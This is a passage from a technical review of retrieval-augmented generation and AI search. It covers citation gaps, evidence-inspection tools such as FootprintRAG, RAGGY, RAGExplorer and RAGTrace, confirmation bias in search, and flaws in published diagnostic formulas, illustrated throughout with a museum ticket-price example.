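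Collecting many answers doesn't solve this. Mehri, Mehrbod and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring AI Search Visibility for AEO and GEO*, examine a formula that researchers often use to study citations:

$$P(\text{cited})=P(\text{cited}\mid\text{received})\times P(\text{received})$$

A page is "received" if it was among the sources the model was given to generate the answer. The formula holds only if the answer never cites a page the model didn't receive. Suppose 20% of answers about the pass cite the museum's price page. The model may have received the page every time and cited it in a fifth of the answers, or received it for only a fifth of the answers and cited it each time. In the first case the museum might try to make the page clearer, while in the second the page needs a better ranking.

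A missing citation is also weak evidence, because answers vary. When Mehri and colleagues sent Google the same query twice on one day, about two thirds of the pages cited in one AI Overview were also cited in the other. A source with a 63% chance of being cited each time would be missing from three answers in a row about 5% of the time. Museum staff who ask three times and never see E therefore can't rule out that Google often cites it.

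### The gap between pages read and pages cited

In *The Attribution Crisis in LLM Search Results*, Strauss, Yang and colleagues (2025) made the largest attempt to measure what citations leave out. They analysed 13,929 answers that users of the comparison site LMArena requested from 11 search models in March and April 2025. For each answer, they subtracted the number of pages cited from the number of pages in the model's search log, and called the difference the attribution gap.

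| | OpenAI GPT-4o | Google Gemini | Perplexity Sonar |
|---|---|---|---|
| Median pages in the log | 2 | 4 | 10 |
| Median pages cited | 2 | 0 | 5 |
| Answers with no page visits in the log | 24% | 34% | 2% |
| Answers with no citations | 25% | 92% | 11% |

The paper's main figure is a statistical estimate that Gemini and Sonar leave about three relevant pages uncited on a standard query with five search results. But Sonar usually visited ten pages, and in the raw data it left a median of five relevant pages uncited.

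GPT-4o seems to cite nearly every page it read, but Strauss and colleagues suspect that OpenAI removes most uncited pages from the log. About 7% of GPT-4o's citations pointed to pages that weren't in the log, and a few tests in OpenAI's own interface showed far more page visits. A small gap between pages read and pages cited can therefore mean either that the company cites more of its sources or that it leaves uncited pages out of the log.

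Strauss and colleagues describe the uncited pages as "consumed" and call the practice exploitation. The data don't support this, because we can't tell from a log entry whether a page affected the answer. If a service retrieves D, the page of opening hours, and leaves it out of an answer about prices, the gap grows by one but nobody loses credit they deserved. E, which matters much more, would count toward the gap only if the log included passages that the service dropped before writing the prompt.

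By July 2026 the gap was hard to measure at all. Mehri and colleagues searched the responses of four services for any list of sources longer than the list of credited ones:

| Service | Responses | Sources listed as candidates | Candidates not credited |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perplexity (programming interface) | 77 | 1,150 | 0 |
| Gemini (programming interface) | 179 | 741 | 0 |
| Google AI Overviews | 1,710 | 10,125, in a single list | can't be measured |
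| ChatGPT (consumer version) | 180 | 1,481 | 1,476 |

ChatGPT's large gap is misleading because the search results it exposed aren't the pool from which it chose. Only 5 of the 604 pages it credited were among those results, so most must have come from somewhere else, such as searches it didn't show.

The zeros for Perplexity and Gemini don't show that these services now cite everything they read. Mehri and colleagues think the lists record which sources the service credited, not which ones it considered. The two studies also used different counting methods. Strauss and colleagues counted links and numbers in the answer's text, while Mehri and colleagues compared fields in the accompanying data. A page could be in Perplexity's "citations" field even if no sentence in the answer referred to it.

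Mehri and colleagues planned a study that treated Perplexity's "search_results" field as a record of what the model read. They withdrew the design when they realised the field was identical to the citation list in every response they had. They run a company that sells measurements of visibility in AI search, but this finding counts against their own methods.

The number of cited pages varies widely between studies. The table compares *From Citation Selection to Citation Absorption* (2026), *Scoring With the Engine* (2026) and *What Drives AI Citations?* (2026).

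| Average pages cited per prompt or answer | ChatGPT | Google | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| *From Citation Selection to Citation Absorption* | 6.9 | 12.1 (AI Overviews) | 16.4 |
| *Scoring With the Engine* | 17.8 | 12.1 | 10.0 |
| *What Drives AI Citations?* | 2.0 | 10.1 (Gemini) | 0.3 |

The studies used different questions, dates and ways of collecting answers, so the table can't show which service cites the most. It does show that a count from one study is weak evidence of how much a service reads.

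Results can differ greatly depending on whether researchers use a service's programming interface or its consumer product. *Sources of Truth* (2026), an audit of answers about mental health, found that OpenAI's gpt-5.4-mini searched the web for only 50.3% of requests sent through the programming interface. The model cited 31 websites in the whole audit, while ChatGPT cited 641 in English alone. Strauss and colleagues also used data from programming interfaces, so their figures may not describe what people saw in the consumer products.

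The queries are only partly visible too. Of the 179 Gemini responses that Mehri and colleagues collected, 108 listed no queries. *Ask Again* (2026), which repeated the same questions many times, got no queries from Gemini. ChatGPT used the same query throughout in only 2 of 400 sets of repeated runs, compared with 298 of 400 for Perplexity, so repeating a question to ChatGPT usually does not repeat the search.

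Strauss and colleagues propose that every service record two standard fields for each retrieved page, an identifier and a relevance score, and return them with the answer. Software for monitoring AI systems can already store both. A reader could see E in seventh place with its score only if the record included pages below the cutoff.

Website owners have one other source of evidence, their own server logs. The museum could check whether a service had fetched the notice shortly before answering. Mehri and colleagues caution that some services don't fetch pages at that point, and that a service can fetch a page without using it.

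### Maps of passages and their distortions

People who run their own RAG system can see every passage in the collection, and some tools display the passages as a map. One simple, open-source tool is RAGxplorer. Ecosyste.ms' *ragxplorer*, a catalogue page for the project, gives a four-line Python example that loads a PDF and queries it about Microsoft's main sources of revenue. RAGxplorer then draws the passages and the question as points, so a developer can see which passages lie near the question.

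Each embedding has hundreds of numbers, but a point on a screen has only two. RAGxplorer relies on UMAP, a method that tries to keep each text close to its nearest neighbours when it reduces the embeddings to two numbers. Some distances inevitably change. A cruder method, which simply drops a number, makes the problem easy to see:

| | Full position | Distance from the question | Position on the map | Distance on the map |
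|---|---|---|---|---|
| Question | (0, 0, 0) | | (0, 0) | |
| Passage X | (0.1, 0, 3) | 3.0 | (0.1, 0) | 0.1 |
| Passage Y | (1, 0, 0) | 1.0 | (1, 0) | 1.0 |

X is three times as far from the question as Y, but looks ten times closer on the map.

UMAP and the similar method t-SNE place points much more carefully, but no method can preserve every distance. In 384 dimensions, up to 385 points can all be the same distance from one another, but on a flat surface at most three can. A flat map of four equally similar passages must therefore show some pairs as closer than others. Both methods also prioritise near neighbours, so the size of the gap between distant clusters means little.

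A map is still useful for finding groups of near-identical passages or a topic that the collection barely covers. To find out why the system chose one passage over another, a developer needs the actual scores. Even an accurate map couldn't explain a reranker's decision, because a reranker doesn't compare embeddings. In the museum case, E would probably appear close to A and B, with nothing to mark it as the newest.

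### FootprintRAG: approving the evidence before the model writes

*FootprintRAG* (Liu, Dong and colleagues, 2026) goes further than a map and lets the user decide which passages the model receives. It is for researchers who already have a collection of papers and want a summary of what it contains about a question.

The team first interviewed eight researchers about how they explore literature. The researchers said that a passage could match a query and still contain only background or repetition, while a lower-ranked passage could hold the specific finding they needed. They also wanted to see only a few of the candidates that an automatic cutoff had removed.

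FootprintRAG works in rounds:

1. An LLM turns the question into several queries. Some search by meaning, and others look for an exact term.
2. For each query, the system retrieves a list of candidates, and a reranker keeps a smaller set.
3. An LLM labels each remaining passage High, Medium or Low, according to how well it supports an answer to the query.
4. An LLM continues, rewrites or stops each line of search, depending on what it has found.
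5. The user removes and adds passages, then confirms the final set.
6. An LLM writes a summary from the confirmed passages, with links back to them.

Figures can also be passages. The system represents each figure by its caption, the surrounding text and an LLM-written description, so it may miss details such as the exact trend in a chart.

The main screen is a matrix in which each row follows one line of search and each column is a round. Every cell has a small map of the retrieved passages, with circles for text and squares for figures. Green, yellow and red stand for High, Medium and Low support. The user can delete a cell, continue the search from it or rewrite its query.

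The maps use t-SNE, which Liu and colleagues treat as an overview rather than an exact measure of distance. All cells share the same map, so two cells with points in the same area have probably found similar material. In a demonstration with ten papers on visualization, searches about benchmarks and chart quality both retrieved passages from VisEval, a benchmark for charts made by LLMs. The team removed some of these passages and added others about misleading charts and failed code. The next query and the new summary covered reliability more broadly. But the tool's designers ran the demonstration themselves, so it shows what an expert user can do with the tool.

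The tool prompts the LLM to give its top label, green, to passages that are strongly relevant "with clear follow-up clues", so green partly means that a passage is promising for the next search. It doesn't mean that the passage is up to date. In the museum case, newspaper article B would probably be green because it answers the question directly.

When the user opens a cell, a revision view lists three groups of passages: those the reranker kept, those it dropped (in grey), and "Related Evidence" from the rest of the collection. FootprintRAG picks the related evidence with a score called ERS, short for Evidence Relation Score, which is a weighted sum of three numbers between 0 and 1:

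$$ERS=\alpha A+\beta S+\gamma Q$$

$A$ is the average similarity between the candidate and the kept passages with High or Medium labels. $Q$ is the candidate's relevance to the query. $S$ rewards variety:

$$S=\frac{1}{1+\text{passages already taken from the same paper}}$$

Users can adjust the weights $\alpha$, $\beta$ and $\gamma$. Here are two invented candidates, with each weight set to one third:

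| Candidate | $A$ | Passages already taken from its paper | $S$ | $Q$ | $ERS$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| F | 0.8 | 2 | 0.33 | 0.7 | 0.61 |
| G | 0.6 | 0 | 1.00 | 0.5 | 0.70 |

F is closer than G to both the useful evidence and the query, but G ranks higher because its paper is new to the summary. Without the variety term, and with the other two terms weighted equally, F would score 0.75 and G would score 0.55.

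The variety term stops one long paper from dominating the summary and brings in work that similarity alone would leave out. However, it can also rank weaker evidence above stronger evidence. With equal weights, taking one passage from a paper lowers the score of each of its other passages by 0.17. To make up for this, a passage's $A$ and $Q$ would have to be higher by 0.5 in total.

The term also counts papers rather than independent findings, so two papers about the same experiment count as two sources. A version for web search that counted websites would penalise the museum's own notice because it comes from the same site as the price page, while a blog that had copied the old price would get the full bonus.

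E would have a different problem in FootprintRAG. The score ranks only passages that the current query didn't retrieve and the user hasn't already included. The query retrieved E before the reranker dropped it, so E would be in the grey group, which this score doesn't rank. The user could easily add E but would first have to notice it.

Ten graduate students and early-career researchers tried the tool with 16 papers on genome visualization. After a short tutorial, they had 35 minutes to explore the papers and produce a summary. They then rated five statements from 1 to 5. The lowest average was 4.4, for the usefulness of the suggested extra passages. The highest was 4.9, for both the ability to revise the evidence and the statement that confirming the evidence increased their trust, though trust ratings don't measure whether people judge answers better.

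The logs are more informative. On average, each participant edited the evidence about 25 times:

| Edit | Average per participant |
|---|---|
| Added a passage suggested by the score | 12.9 |
| Removed a passage the reranker had kept | 10.6 |
| Added a passage the reranker had dropped | 1.6 |

They also changed the direction of the search 8.7 times and revised the summary 3.7 times, so they clearly used the controls, mostly before the text existed. But they rarely used the group in which E would appear. The dropped passages may have been less useful, or people may have paid more attention to the ranked suggestions. The study's data aren't enough to separate these explanations.

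The study also doesn't show that the edits improved the summaries. It had no control condition in which people wrote summaries with an ordinary RAG system, and Liu and colleagues don't report checking the summaries for accuracy or coverage. A researcher can also get to know a collection of 16 papers quite well, which is impossible with the web. The team suggests that larger collections would need ways to group or hide rows of the matrix.

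### RAGGY: testing selection settings as a developer

Developers have a different kind of control, because they can change the rules a system uses to select passages for every future question. *RAG Without the Lag* (Romero Lauro, Shankar and colleagues, 2025) presents RAGGY, a tool for doing this. The developer writes a RAG system in Python, and RAGGY opens a browser page with a panel for each step: the query, the retrieval, the language model and the answer.

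The retrieval panel lists every passage in the collection, sorted by relevance, with a box to select or deselect each one. In the museum case, a developer could scroll down to E, select it and run the remaining steps to see whether the answer changed to 52 euros. RAGTrace's heatmap and RAGExplorer's what-if test do more to help a developer find which step caused an error.

RAGGY draws a histogram of all passages' similarity scores above the list and highlights the selected passages. The histogram shows the scores directly, so it avoids the distortions of a map. If most passages have nearly the same score, the developer can see that the retrieval method barely distinguishes between them and that the cutoff is close to arbitrary.

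Developers can also change the length of the passages, the overlap between them, the number to keep and the retrieval method. Changing the length normally means splitting the whole collection again and creating a new index, which can take hours. RAGGY creates hundreds of indexes in advance, for passages of 100 to 2,000 characters and four retrieval methods. This can take more than an hour, but each later change takes less than a second. RAGGY also saves the state of the program at each step, so a developer can change one step and rerun only what follows.

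Twelve engineers experienced in building RAG systems tested RAGGY in one-hour sessions. They tried to improve a question-answering system for 220 documents from a hospital's website. Eleven of them checked the retrieved passages first. On average, 71.3% of each participant's changes to the retrieval settings would have required a new index in an ordinary system.

The 71.3% figure suggests that slow indexing discourages developers from testing these settings at all. The six practitioners the team interviewed beforehand had never changed passage length during development because doing so was too slow. The figure doesn't measure time saved, because people make more changes when each one takes a second.

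Eleven participants also responded to badly chosen passages by making the passages longer. This may have more to do with the original system, which used passages of only 200 characters (roughly two sentences), than with RAG in general. The twelfth participant blamed a vague query and added a step to rewrite it, but when that didn't work, made the passages longer as well.

Romero Lauro and colleagues found that participants who made similar changes often gave different or incorrect reasons for them. They could see that an answer had improved, but not why. A wrong explanation can mislead a developer who later applies the same fix to a different problem. Several participants asked for a way to compare many questions and settings at once, which would at least show whether a fix worked beyond the example on the screen. Others wanted to see where a passage came from, including one who said, "I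 just want to see the document in full."

### Whether users correct the system or confirm their own view

Letting people control the evidence is risky because they can remove passages they disagree with as well as passages that are mistaken. A museum visitor who remembers paying 48 euros might delete E because it contradicts two other pages. The model would then write the wrong price from passages the visitor had approved.

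The FootprintRAG study can't show how often this happens, because it counted removals but didn't record what participants believed beforehand. Its topic was also genome visualization, which few people have strong feelings about. The closest experiments tested what people choose to search for rather than what they remove.

Sharma, Liao and Xiao (2024), in *Generative Echo Chamber?*, gave 115 people a controversial topic, such as universal health care in the United States. Each person used an ordinary search engine, an LLM search system, or the same LLM system with references. All three drew on the same balanced set of documents. For each person, the researchers took the percentage of queries that favoured the person's existing view and subtracted the percentage that went against it:

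| System | Lean towards the person's own view |
|---|---|
| Ordinary search | 1.5 points |
| LLM search without references | 15.0 points |
| LLM search with references | 16.2 points |

People in both LLM groups searched in a more one-sided way than people who used ordinary search, and references made no difference. They also showed a larger gap between how strongly they agreed with a new article on their own side and with an opposing one. But their stated opinions hardly changed, and the arguments in the essays were about equally one-sided in all three groups. The balanced documents may have limited the effect of the one-sided queries, and a live web search wouldn't necessarily return a balanced set.

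*The narrow search effect and how broadening search promotes belief updating* (Leung and Urminsky, 2025) reports 21 studies with almost 10,000 participants. People's search terms tended to match their beliefs on all six topics in the first study, though the correlations were weak (0.13 to 0.24). In the studies that asked about motives, only 5–11% of participants said they had wanted to confirm what they already believed. Most of the bias therefore seems to be unintentional, and people may also fail to notice it when they choose passages.

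The team tried several remedies. A second search didn't help, although this test had only 130 participants. In another study, people searched for either the benefits or the risks of caffeine, and the two groups' opinions afterwards differed by 1.67 points on a 7-point scale. When the researchers first asked them to imagine the results of the opposite search, the difference fell to 0.87.

Researchers also changed the results without telling participants. In one experiment, 793 people asked a chatbot how age affects mental abilities. Half received the most relevant answer, and half received an answer that covered several viewpoints. The broader answers led to more positive beliefs about ageing (3.98 against 3.40), and people found them just as useful and relevant.

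Leung and Urminsky conclude that changing the system works better than prompting the user. The evidence for this is limited, because they tested the two approaches in separate experiments and the prompt cut the difference almost in half. Beliefs can also change without becoming more accurate. Still, the results suggest that a service can broaden the evidence without making its answers seem less relevant.

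Users still influence selection when they leave it to the model. *Cognitive Bias Signatures in Search-Equipped LLM Agents* (2026) planted a hypothesis in the conversation before an LLM agent began to search. A wrong hypothesis lowered accuracy by up to 43.5 percentage points, although the effect varied widely between models. With OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna and Sol, this was mainly because the searches found less evidence against the hypothesis. Other models opened that evidence and still answered wrongly. In the museum case, the question "The pass is still 48 euros, isn't it?" might lead an agent to search for "48 euros", which would make E even harder to find.

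The planted hypothesis can affect a search simply because the agent repeats the hypothesis's words in its query and the search engine matches them. The paper acknowledges that its experiment can't separate this effect from a real preference for evidence that agrees with the hypothesis, but the user gets one-sided evidence in either case.

To test evidence editing directly, researchers could ask people for their views on a disputed question, give them a balanced set of passages and let half the participants edit the set before the model writes. They could then check whether people removed more passages that opposed their views than passages that supported them, and whether editing made the answers more accurate. Until someone runs such a test, it would be sensible for tools to save the removed passages with the answer, so that a second reader can see that E was available and somebody took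 it out.

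## Fault location: telling a retrieval error from a generation error

In the museum example, the visitor got the wrong price because notice E never reached the model. But the model could also have written "48 euros [B]" if it had received E and failed to use it. Fault location means working out which step of the system went wrong, so a developer knows what to fix.

Developers usually suspect retrieval. Romero Lauro and colleagues noticed that the engineers who tested RAGGY checked the retrieved passages first, even when the answer looked like a reasoning mistake. One engineer explained that adjusting the prompt won't help if the model is working from bad passages.

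The habit is sensible, because checking whether the passages contain the answer takes little time, and no prompt can make up for a missing fact. But retrieval and generation can both fail on the same question. If the model would ignore E even if it were retrieved, a developer who fixes the ranking will still get 48.

### Seven failure points and RAGExplorer's checks

*Seven Failure Points When Engineering a Retrieval Augmented Generation System* (Barnett, Kurniawan and colleagues, 2024) lists what can go wrong in these systems, based on three that the team built. One helps PhD students analyse papers, one answers students' questions about a university course, and one answers biomedical questions. For the biomedical system, GPT-4 answered 1,000 questions, and the team then read 40 problem cases and every answer an automatic grader had marked wrong. They don't report how often each failure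 occurred, so a developer can't tell from the list which one to suspect first.

*RAGExplorer* (Tian, Feng and colleagues, 2026) turned the list into a series of automatic checks. The tool uses MultiHop-RAG, a set of 2,556 questions about English news articles. Most questions need evidence from several articles, and the dataset marks the exact sentences required. The model must return an answer of at most three words and the sentences it relied on, in a structured format called JSON.

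An LLM first compares each answer with the reference answer. If they match, RAGExplorer labels the answer correct and stops. Otherwise it works down this list and assigns the first label that applies:

| Label | Meaning in Barnett and colleagues' list | RAGExplorer's check |
|---|---|---|
| Missing content | The documents don't contain the answer, but the system gives one | The reference answer is "insufficient information" |
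| Wrong format | The model ignores a request for a table, list or other format | The output is not valid JSON |
| Missed the top-ranked documents | The answer ranks too low for the search to return it | Less than 70% of the evidence is among the reranker's candidates |
| Not in context | The search finds the answer, but it doesn't reach the prompt | Less than 70% of the evidence is in the final context |
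| Not extracted | The answer is in the context, but the model fails to pick it out | All the evidence is in the final context |
| Incorrect specificity | The answer is too general or too specific | An LLM judge decides |
| Incomplete | The answer leaves out information that was in the context | An LLM judge decides |

The judge can also choose "unknown".

Suppose the test set includes the museum question, with 52 euros as the reference answer and one sentence from E as the evidence. The answer "48 euros" is wrong, the question is answerable, and the output is valid JSON. The result of the next check depends on how many candidates the reranker receives. If it receives ten, E is included in seventh place but doesn't make the final four, so the label is "not in context". If it receives five, E is not among them, and the label is "missed the top-ranked documents".

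Both labels correctly place the fault in selection, but in the first case the developer should look at the reranker or keep more passages, and in the second the developer should look at the search itself.

The result also depends on the test set being up to date. If the reference answer dated from October, RAGExplorer would label 48 euros correct. A better system that found E and answered 52 would get the label "not extracted" if its context also included price page A, the evidence for the old answer.

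### How the threshold and the order affect the diagnosis

With a 70% threshold, a question with two or three evidence sentences needs all of them, because one out of two is 50% and two out of three is 67%. One can be missing only if the question has at least four.

Tian and colleagues chose 70% because RAG systems often answered correctly with part of the evidence. Correct answers therefore don't always require complete evidence, but the checks apply only to wrong answers, where a missing sentence is an obvious possible cause of the error.

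If a question needs four sentences of evidence and only three reach the model, the case passes both retrieval checks with 75% of the evidence. The "not extracted" label doesn't apply because the evidence is incomplete, so the case goes to the LLM judge. The judge receives the question, the reference answer and the model's output, but not the full set of retrieved passages. It can choose only "incorrect specificity", "incomplete" or "unknown", so an error caused by the missing sentence could be labelled a generation error.

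The order also means that, if the software follows the paper's description literally, every wrong answer with complete evidence is labelled "not extracted" before it reaches the judge. The judge then receives only cases in which some evidence is missing, but Barnett and colleagues use "incomplete" for answers that leave out information that was in the context. If a model has all the evidence and answers "France" when the expected answer is "Paris", that answer would also be labelled "not extracted", although the paper gives it as an example of incorrect specificity.

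RAGExplorer stops at the first label that applies, which also hides other faults. It labels a badly formatted answer a format error even if retrieval failed too. It doesn't check correct answers any further, so it misses cases where retrieval failed and the model answered from what it learned in training. Those answers may become wrong once the facts change.

Other systems leave more of the diagnosis to an LLM. *RAGXplain* (Cohen, Houri and colleagues, 2025) uses one to turn a set of scores into a written explanation and a prioritised list of repairs. *Doctor-RAG* (2026) trains a model on a stronger model's diagnoses to identify the type of error and the first faulty step. The trained model needs both the correct answer and the record of the system's steps.

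One of *Doctor-RAG*'s four error types is retrieval that fails because of earlier bad reasoning, a category useful for systems that search more than once. For example, if a system's earlier reasoning was based on the pass costing 48 euros, its next query may miss E. A better search engine might not help, because the mistake is in the query.

### Comparing two systems question by question

RAGExplorer is mainly for comparing whole systems. A developer selects several embedding models, rerankers, answering models and passage lengths, and the tool tests every combination. It shows the results in a matrix with a column for each combination and a row for each option. Bars above the matrix show each combination's score, and bars on the right show the average score of all combinations that use a given option.

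The bars can show accuracy or one of three retrieval measures. Recall is the share of relevant documents that appear in the top $k$. Mean reciprocal rank averages $1/r$ over all questions, where $r$ is the rank of the first relevant document. If E, ranked seventh, is the only relevant document for the museum question, recall at four is 0 and the reciprocal rank is 1/7. Mean average precision uses the rank of every relevant document.

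When the developer selects two columns, a flow diagram shows how their outcomes differ. Each side lists the possible labels, and the width of each band shows how many questions moved from one label to another. Suppose two systems each answer 60 of 100 questions correctly. The second might have fixed ten retrieval errors and introduced ten generation errors, which the accuracy scores would not show.

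Clicking a band lists the questions in it. For each question, RAGExplorer draws two vertical tracks with the passages each system retrieved, the most relevant at the top, and joins similar passages with lines. It measures similarity with the Jaccard index:

$$J=\frac{\text{different words that both passages contain}}{\text{different words that at least one of them contains}}$$

A line appears if the index is above 0.3, though users can change this threshold. "An annual pass costs 48 euros" and "An annual pass costs 52 euros from 1 November" share five of their ten distinct words, so they score 0.5. The tool would join them even though they give different prices.

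The index can also miss a real match between passages of different lengths. If a short passage has 50 different words and a long passage with 200 contains all of them, the score is only 0.25. The lines help the developer spot a passage that has moved up or down, but the developer still has to read the text. A side panel helps by underlining the marked evidence in orange and the sentences the model cited in blue.

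In the first case study, an expert wanted to know how much neighbouring passages should overlap. Common advice is 10–20% of the passage length, while some recent research favours no overlap. The expert tested overlaps of 0, 100 and 200 with passage sizes of 500 and 2,000, without a reranker. Average accuracy and the retrieval measures were almost the same for all three overlaps.

The flow diagram showed that, with passages of 500, removing the overlap led to fewer "missed the top-ranked documents" errors but more "not in context" errors. For one group of questions, the system found more of the evidence without overlap but ranked it too low to reach the model. A likely reason it found more is that overlapping passages repeat text, so a list of the same length covers less of the collection.

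Tian and colleagues call the version without overlap superior in recall. The higher recall helps only if a later step can use the extra evidence, because the model still didn't receive it. The expert's next step was to add a reranker, but the paper doesn't report whether this raised accuracy.

The second expert expected larger models to do better. The results were:

| Embedding model | Reranker | Passage size | Accuracy |
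|---|---|---|---|
| 8 billion parameters | 8 billion parameters | 2,000 | 55% |
| 0.6 billion parameters | 0.6 billion parameters | 2,000 | 59% |
| 4 billion parameters | 0.6 billion parameters | 500 | 60% |

All the models belong to the Qwen3 family. The system with the larger models had many more "not in context" and "not extracted" errors. For one question, the smaller models ranked the evidence near the top, while the larger ones ranked it at the bottom. The expert concluded that the larger embedding model had retrieved too many similar but distracting passages, which interfered with the reranking.

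The accuracy figures don't establish this because the first two rows differ in both the embedding model and the reranker, and either could be responsible. The tool also tested the two mixed combinations, and comparing those with the first two rows would help separate the effects.

The 60% result is even weaker evidence. Tian and colleagues emphasise the gain of five points over the largest models, but the gain over the smallest is only one point, or about 26 of the 2,556 questions. That could easily be chance, especially since the expert picked the best of about a dozen combinations on the same questions. The four-point gap between the first two rows is about 100 questions and harder to attribute to chance. A developer can reasonably conclude that larger components don't guarantee a better system, but not that this mix is the best.

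### Whether removing a passage shows what caused the error

RAGExplorer also lets the developer switch off a passage and generate the answer again. If the answer changes from wrong to right, Tian and colleagues treat this as "direct, empirical evidence confirming the chunk's causal role in the failure". The reasoning has several steps:

1. With passage P in the context, the answer was wrong.
2. Without P, the answer was right.
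3. So P made the difference.
4. So P caused the error, and the system should keep such passages out.

The third step assumes that the answer would have stayed wrong if the developer had changed nothing. Many systems choose words partly at random, so the same prompt can produce a wrong answer once and a correct one the next time. Suppose the system answers correctly 20% of the time with its original context. If a developer removes each of five passages in turn and none of them affects the answer, the chance of at least one correct answer is $1-0.8^5$, or about 67%. Running the original prompt several times would show whether the answer varies without any change to the context.

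Removing P also shortens the prompt and moves the other passages. In the RAGE demonstrations, changing the order of the documents was enough to change the answer. A developer can control for these changes by replacing P with an irrelevant passage of the same length. If the answer still becomes correct, the content of P probably mattered.

Even if P did make the difference, the fourth step doesn't follow. Suppose the context contains only A and E, and the model writes 48. When the developer removes A, the model writes 52. A contributed to the error, but retrieving it was reasonable because it is the museum's own price page. The model should have noticed that the price in E applies from 1 November. The developer could filter out old pages or tell the model to compare dates, but the removal test doesn't show which would work better for other questions.

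A failed test can also mislead. In the original museum example, A and B duplicate each other, so removing just one doesn't change the answer, and removing sources can't give the model access to 52.

The developer needs to add E instead. If the answer changes to 52, the model can use the notice, and the search or ranking needs fixing. If the answer stays at 48, the model needs fixing too. This test locates the fault better because it shows whether fixing retrieval alone is enough.

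RAGGY allows this test and also lets developers edit the output of an intermediate step and see how that affects later steps. For example, they can replace the rewritten query with "Harbour Museum price change November" and check whether E rises into the top four.

RAGGY can save a correct answer and compare later answers with it by embedding similarity. "The pass costs 48 euros" and "The pass costs 52 euros" would probably score as very similar. The score may help with longer answers, but a developer should compare prices, dates and names directly.

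### RAGTrace: from a map of failures to a repair

RAGTrace, the tool built by Cheng and colleagues, covers one system in more detail. It helps the user find a suspicious question, examine the passages retrieved for it, try a repair and test it on similar questions.

The first screen shows the collection as a t-SNE heatmap, with darker areas containing more passages. When the user selects a question, the tool highlights the surrounding square and lists its main topics. The map shows at most 20,000 passages, about one in a thousand of the roughly 20 million in the collection used for the team's user study, so an empty area doesn't mean that the collection lacks the topic.

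Beside the heatmap, a graph sorts test questions by four kinds of problem:

- **Retrieval failure:** the search misses important passages, or its results are too scattered.
- **Prompt fragility:** small changes in wording lead to different results.
- **Generation anomaly:** the answer contains unsupported content or wrong citations.
- **Standard anomaly:** the reference answer, the test question or the knowledge base is wrong or out of date.

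Each problem has a fixed point on the graph that attracts questions scoring highly for it, and the questions repel one another so that they don't overlap. The last category is a good addition because it would cover a museum test set that still lists 48 euros as the correct answer.

A question's position shows which problems are relatively strong, but not how serious they are. A question with four high scores and a question with four low ones could both end up in the middle, so the user has to check the separate bars that show each score.

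The next screen, the Chunk-Relink Graph, compares three sets of retrieved passages: the original results, the results after a change, and a reference set. Lines connect passages that appear in more than one set. RAGTrace gets the reference set by searching for the question and the correct answer together. For the museum, it would search for something like "How much is an annual pass to the Harbour Museum? 52 euros", which would probably put E near the top. The developer could then see that the original results lacked it.

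This shortcut is useful when nobody has marked the evidence. But the reference set is just the passages that best match the combined text, and a page about a 52-euro family ticket might match too. The developer still needs to check that the passages support the answer.

RAGTrace also marks the answer's names in blue, well-supported text in green and uncertain text in orange, and links the names to passages. The user can change the evidence and watch the markings update. Finally, the user tests the repair on similar questions. A radar chart for each question shows the scores of the original configuration and of the RAG system before and after the repair.

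In an invented example from the paper, a researcher called Alex asks for the dog's name in *Tom and Jerry*. Information about the dog, Spike, is scattered, and the one passage with a complete answer ranks too low. Alex tries HyDE, a method in which a model writes a hypothetical answer and the system searches for passages similar to it. The complete passage then ranks higher, and the scores for similar questions improve.

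The same repair could make the museum error worse, because a model that learned the old price might include 48 euros in its hypothetical answer, which would favour A and B over E. Testing a repair on other questions is therefore worthwhile, as long as the scores measure the right thing.

### Checking RAGTrace's scores

As printed in the preprint, the formulas for RAGTrace's four scores have serious problems. The retrieval failure value is

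$$R_{\text{fail}}=\alpha\,\frac{\sum_{c_k\in C_{\text{gold}}}T_\theta\bigl(\text{sim}(c_k,C_{\text{ret}})\bigr)}{|C_{\text{gold}}|}+\beta\,\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\text{Entropy}\bigl(\text{sim}(c_i,C_{\text{ret}})\bigr)$$

$C_{\text{gold}}$ is the set of passages that the search should find, and $C_{\text{ret}}$ is the set it found. The function $T_\theta$ indicates success when a passage's similarity to the retrieved passages exceeds the threshold $\theta$. The second term is higher when the results are more scattered. The weights $\alpha$ and $\beta$ set how much each term counts.

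The first term is therefore the share of important passages found, so it raises the failure value when retrieval succeeds. Suppose E is the only important passage, both weights are 0.5 and the second term's average is 0.4. If $T_\theta$ is 0 when the search misses E and 1 when it finds E, the failure value is 0.2 without E and 0.7 with it. Replacing the first term with one minus the share found would fix this.

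The threshold causes a separate problem. A, B and E have similar wording, so the formula could count E as found because A is close enough to it. For questions about prices or dates, it would be safer to check whether the search returned the exact passage.

The prompt fragility formula also goes the wrong way. It averages the similarity between the passages that different versions of a prompt retrieve:

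$$C_{\text{sem}}=\underset{p\ne q,\;a\in R_p}{\text{mean}}\;\max_{b\in R_q}\,\text{sim}(a,b)$$

Here $R_p$ and $R_q$ are the sets of passages that two versions of the prompt, $p$ and $q$, retrieve. (The paper's text swaps the numbering of prompts and passages, but the formula compares prompts only if the sets are defined this way.) The value is 1 when every version of the prompt retrieves the same passages, even though that is the least fragile result possible.

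The value for generation anomalies combines the model's average confidence with the share of its citations that point to wrong or irrelevant passages:

$$A_{\text{gen}}=0.5\times\text{confidence}+0.5\times\text{share of wrong citations}$$

An answer with 90% confidence and no wrong citations scores 0.45, while one with 30% confidence and 20% wrong citations scores 0.25. The formula adds confidence even when the answer has no error, so it can't be defended just by arguing that a confident error is worse than a hesitant one. Using one minus confidence instead would change the scores to 0.05 and 0.45, respectively.

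The last value, for standard anomalies, is

$$R_{\text{hall}}=0.4\times\text{GPTCheck(output)}+0.6\times\text{FactScore(output)}$$

GPTCheck checks for uncertainty, and FactScore checks facts against a knowledge base. Both examine the model's output, but the category concerns faults in the reference answer or the test itself. If FactScore has its usual meaning, the share of facts that are supported, more accurate answers would also raise it.

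These may be mistakes in the write-up rather than the software. The team has released its code, so developers can check how it calculates the scores before relying on them. If the software uses the printed formulas, the graph would pull questions towards "retrieval failure" partly because retrieval had worked. The passages and linked results would still be useful, since they don't depend on these scores.

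### XGraphRAG: errors made before anyone asks

Some faults occur while the system prepares its documents. These faults are particularly common with knowledge graphs, which store information as entities, such as people and organisations, and the relationships between them. An LLM extracts entities and relationships from each passage, merges those with the same name and writes summaries of groups of related entities. When a user asks a question, the system retrieves parts of the graph and the summaries. Building and searching the graph can take hundreds or thousands of LLM calls, and an omission in any of them can affect later answers.

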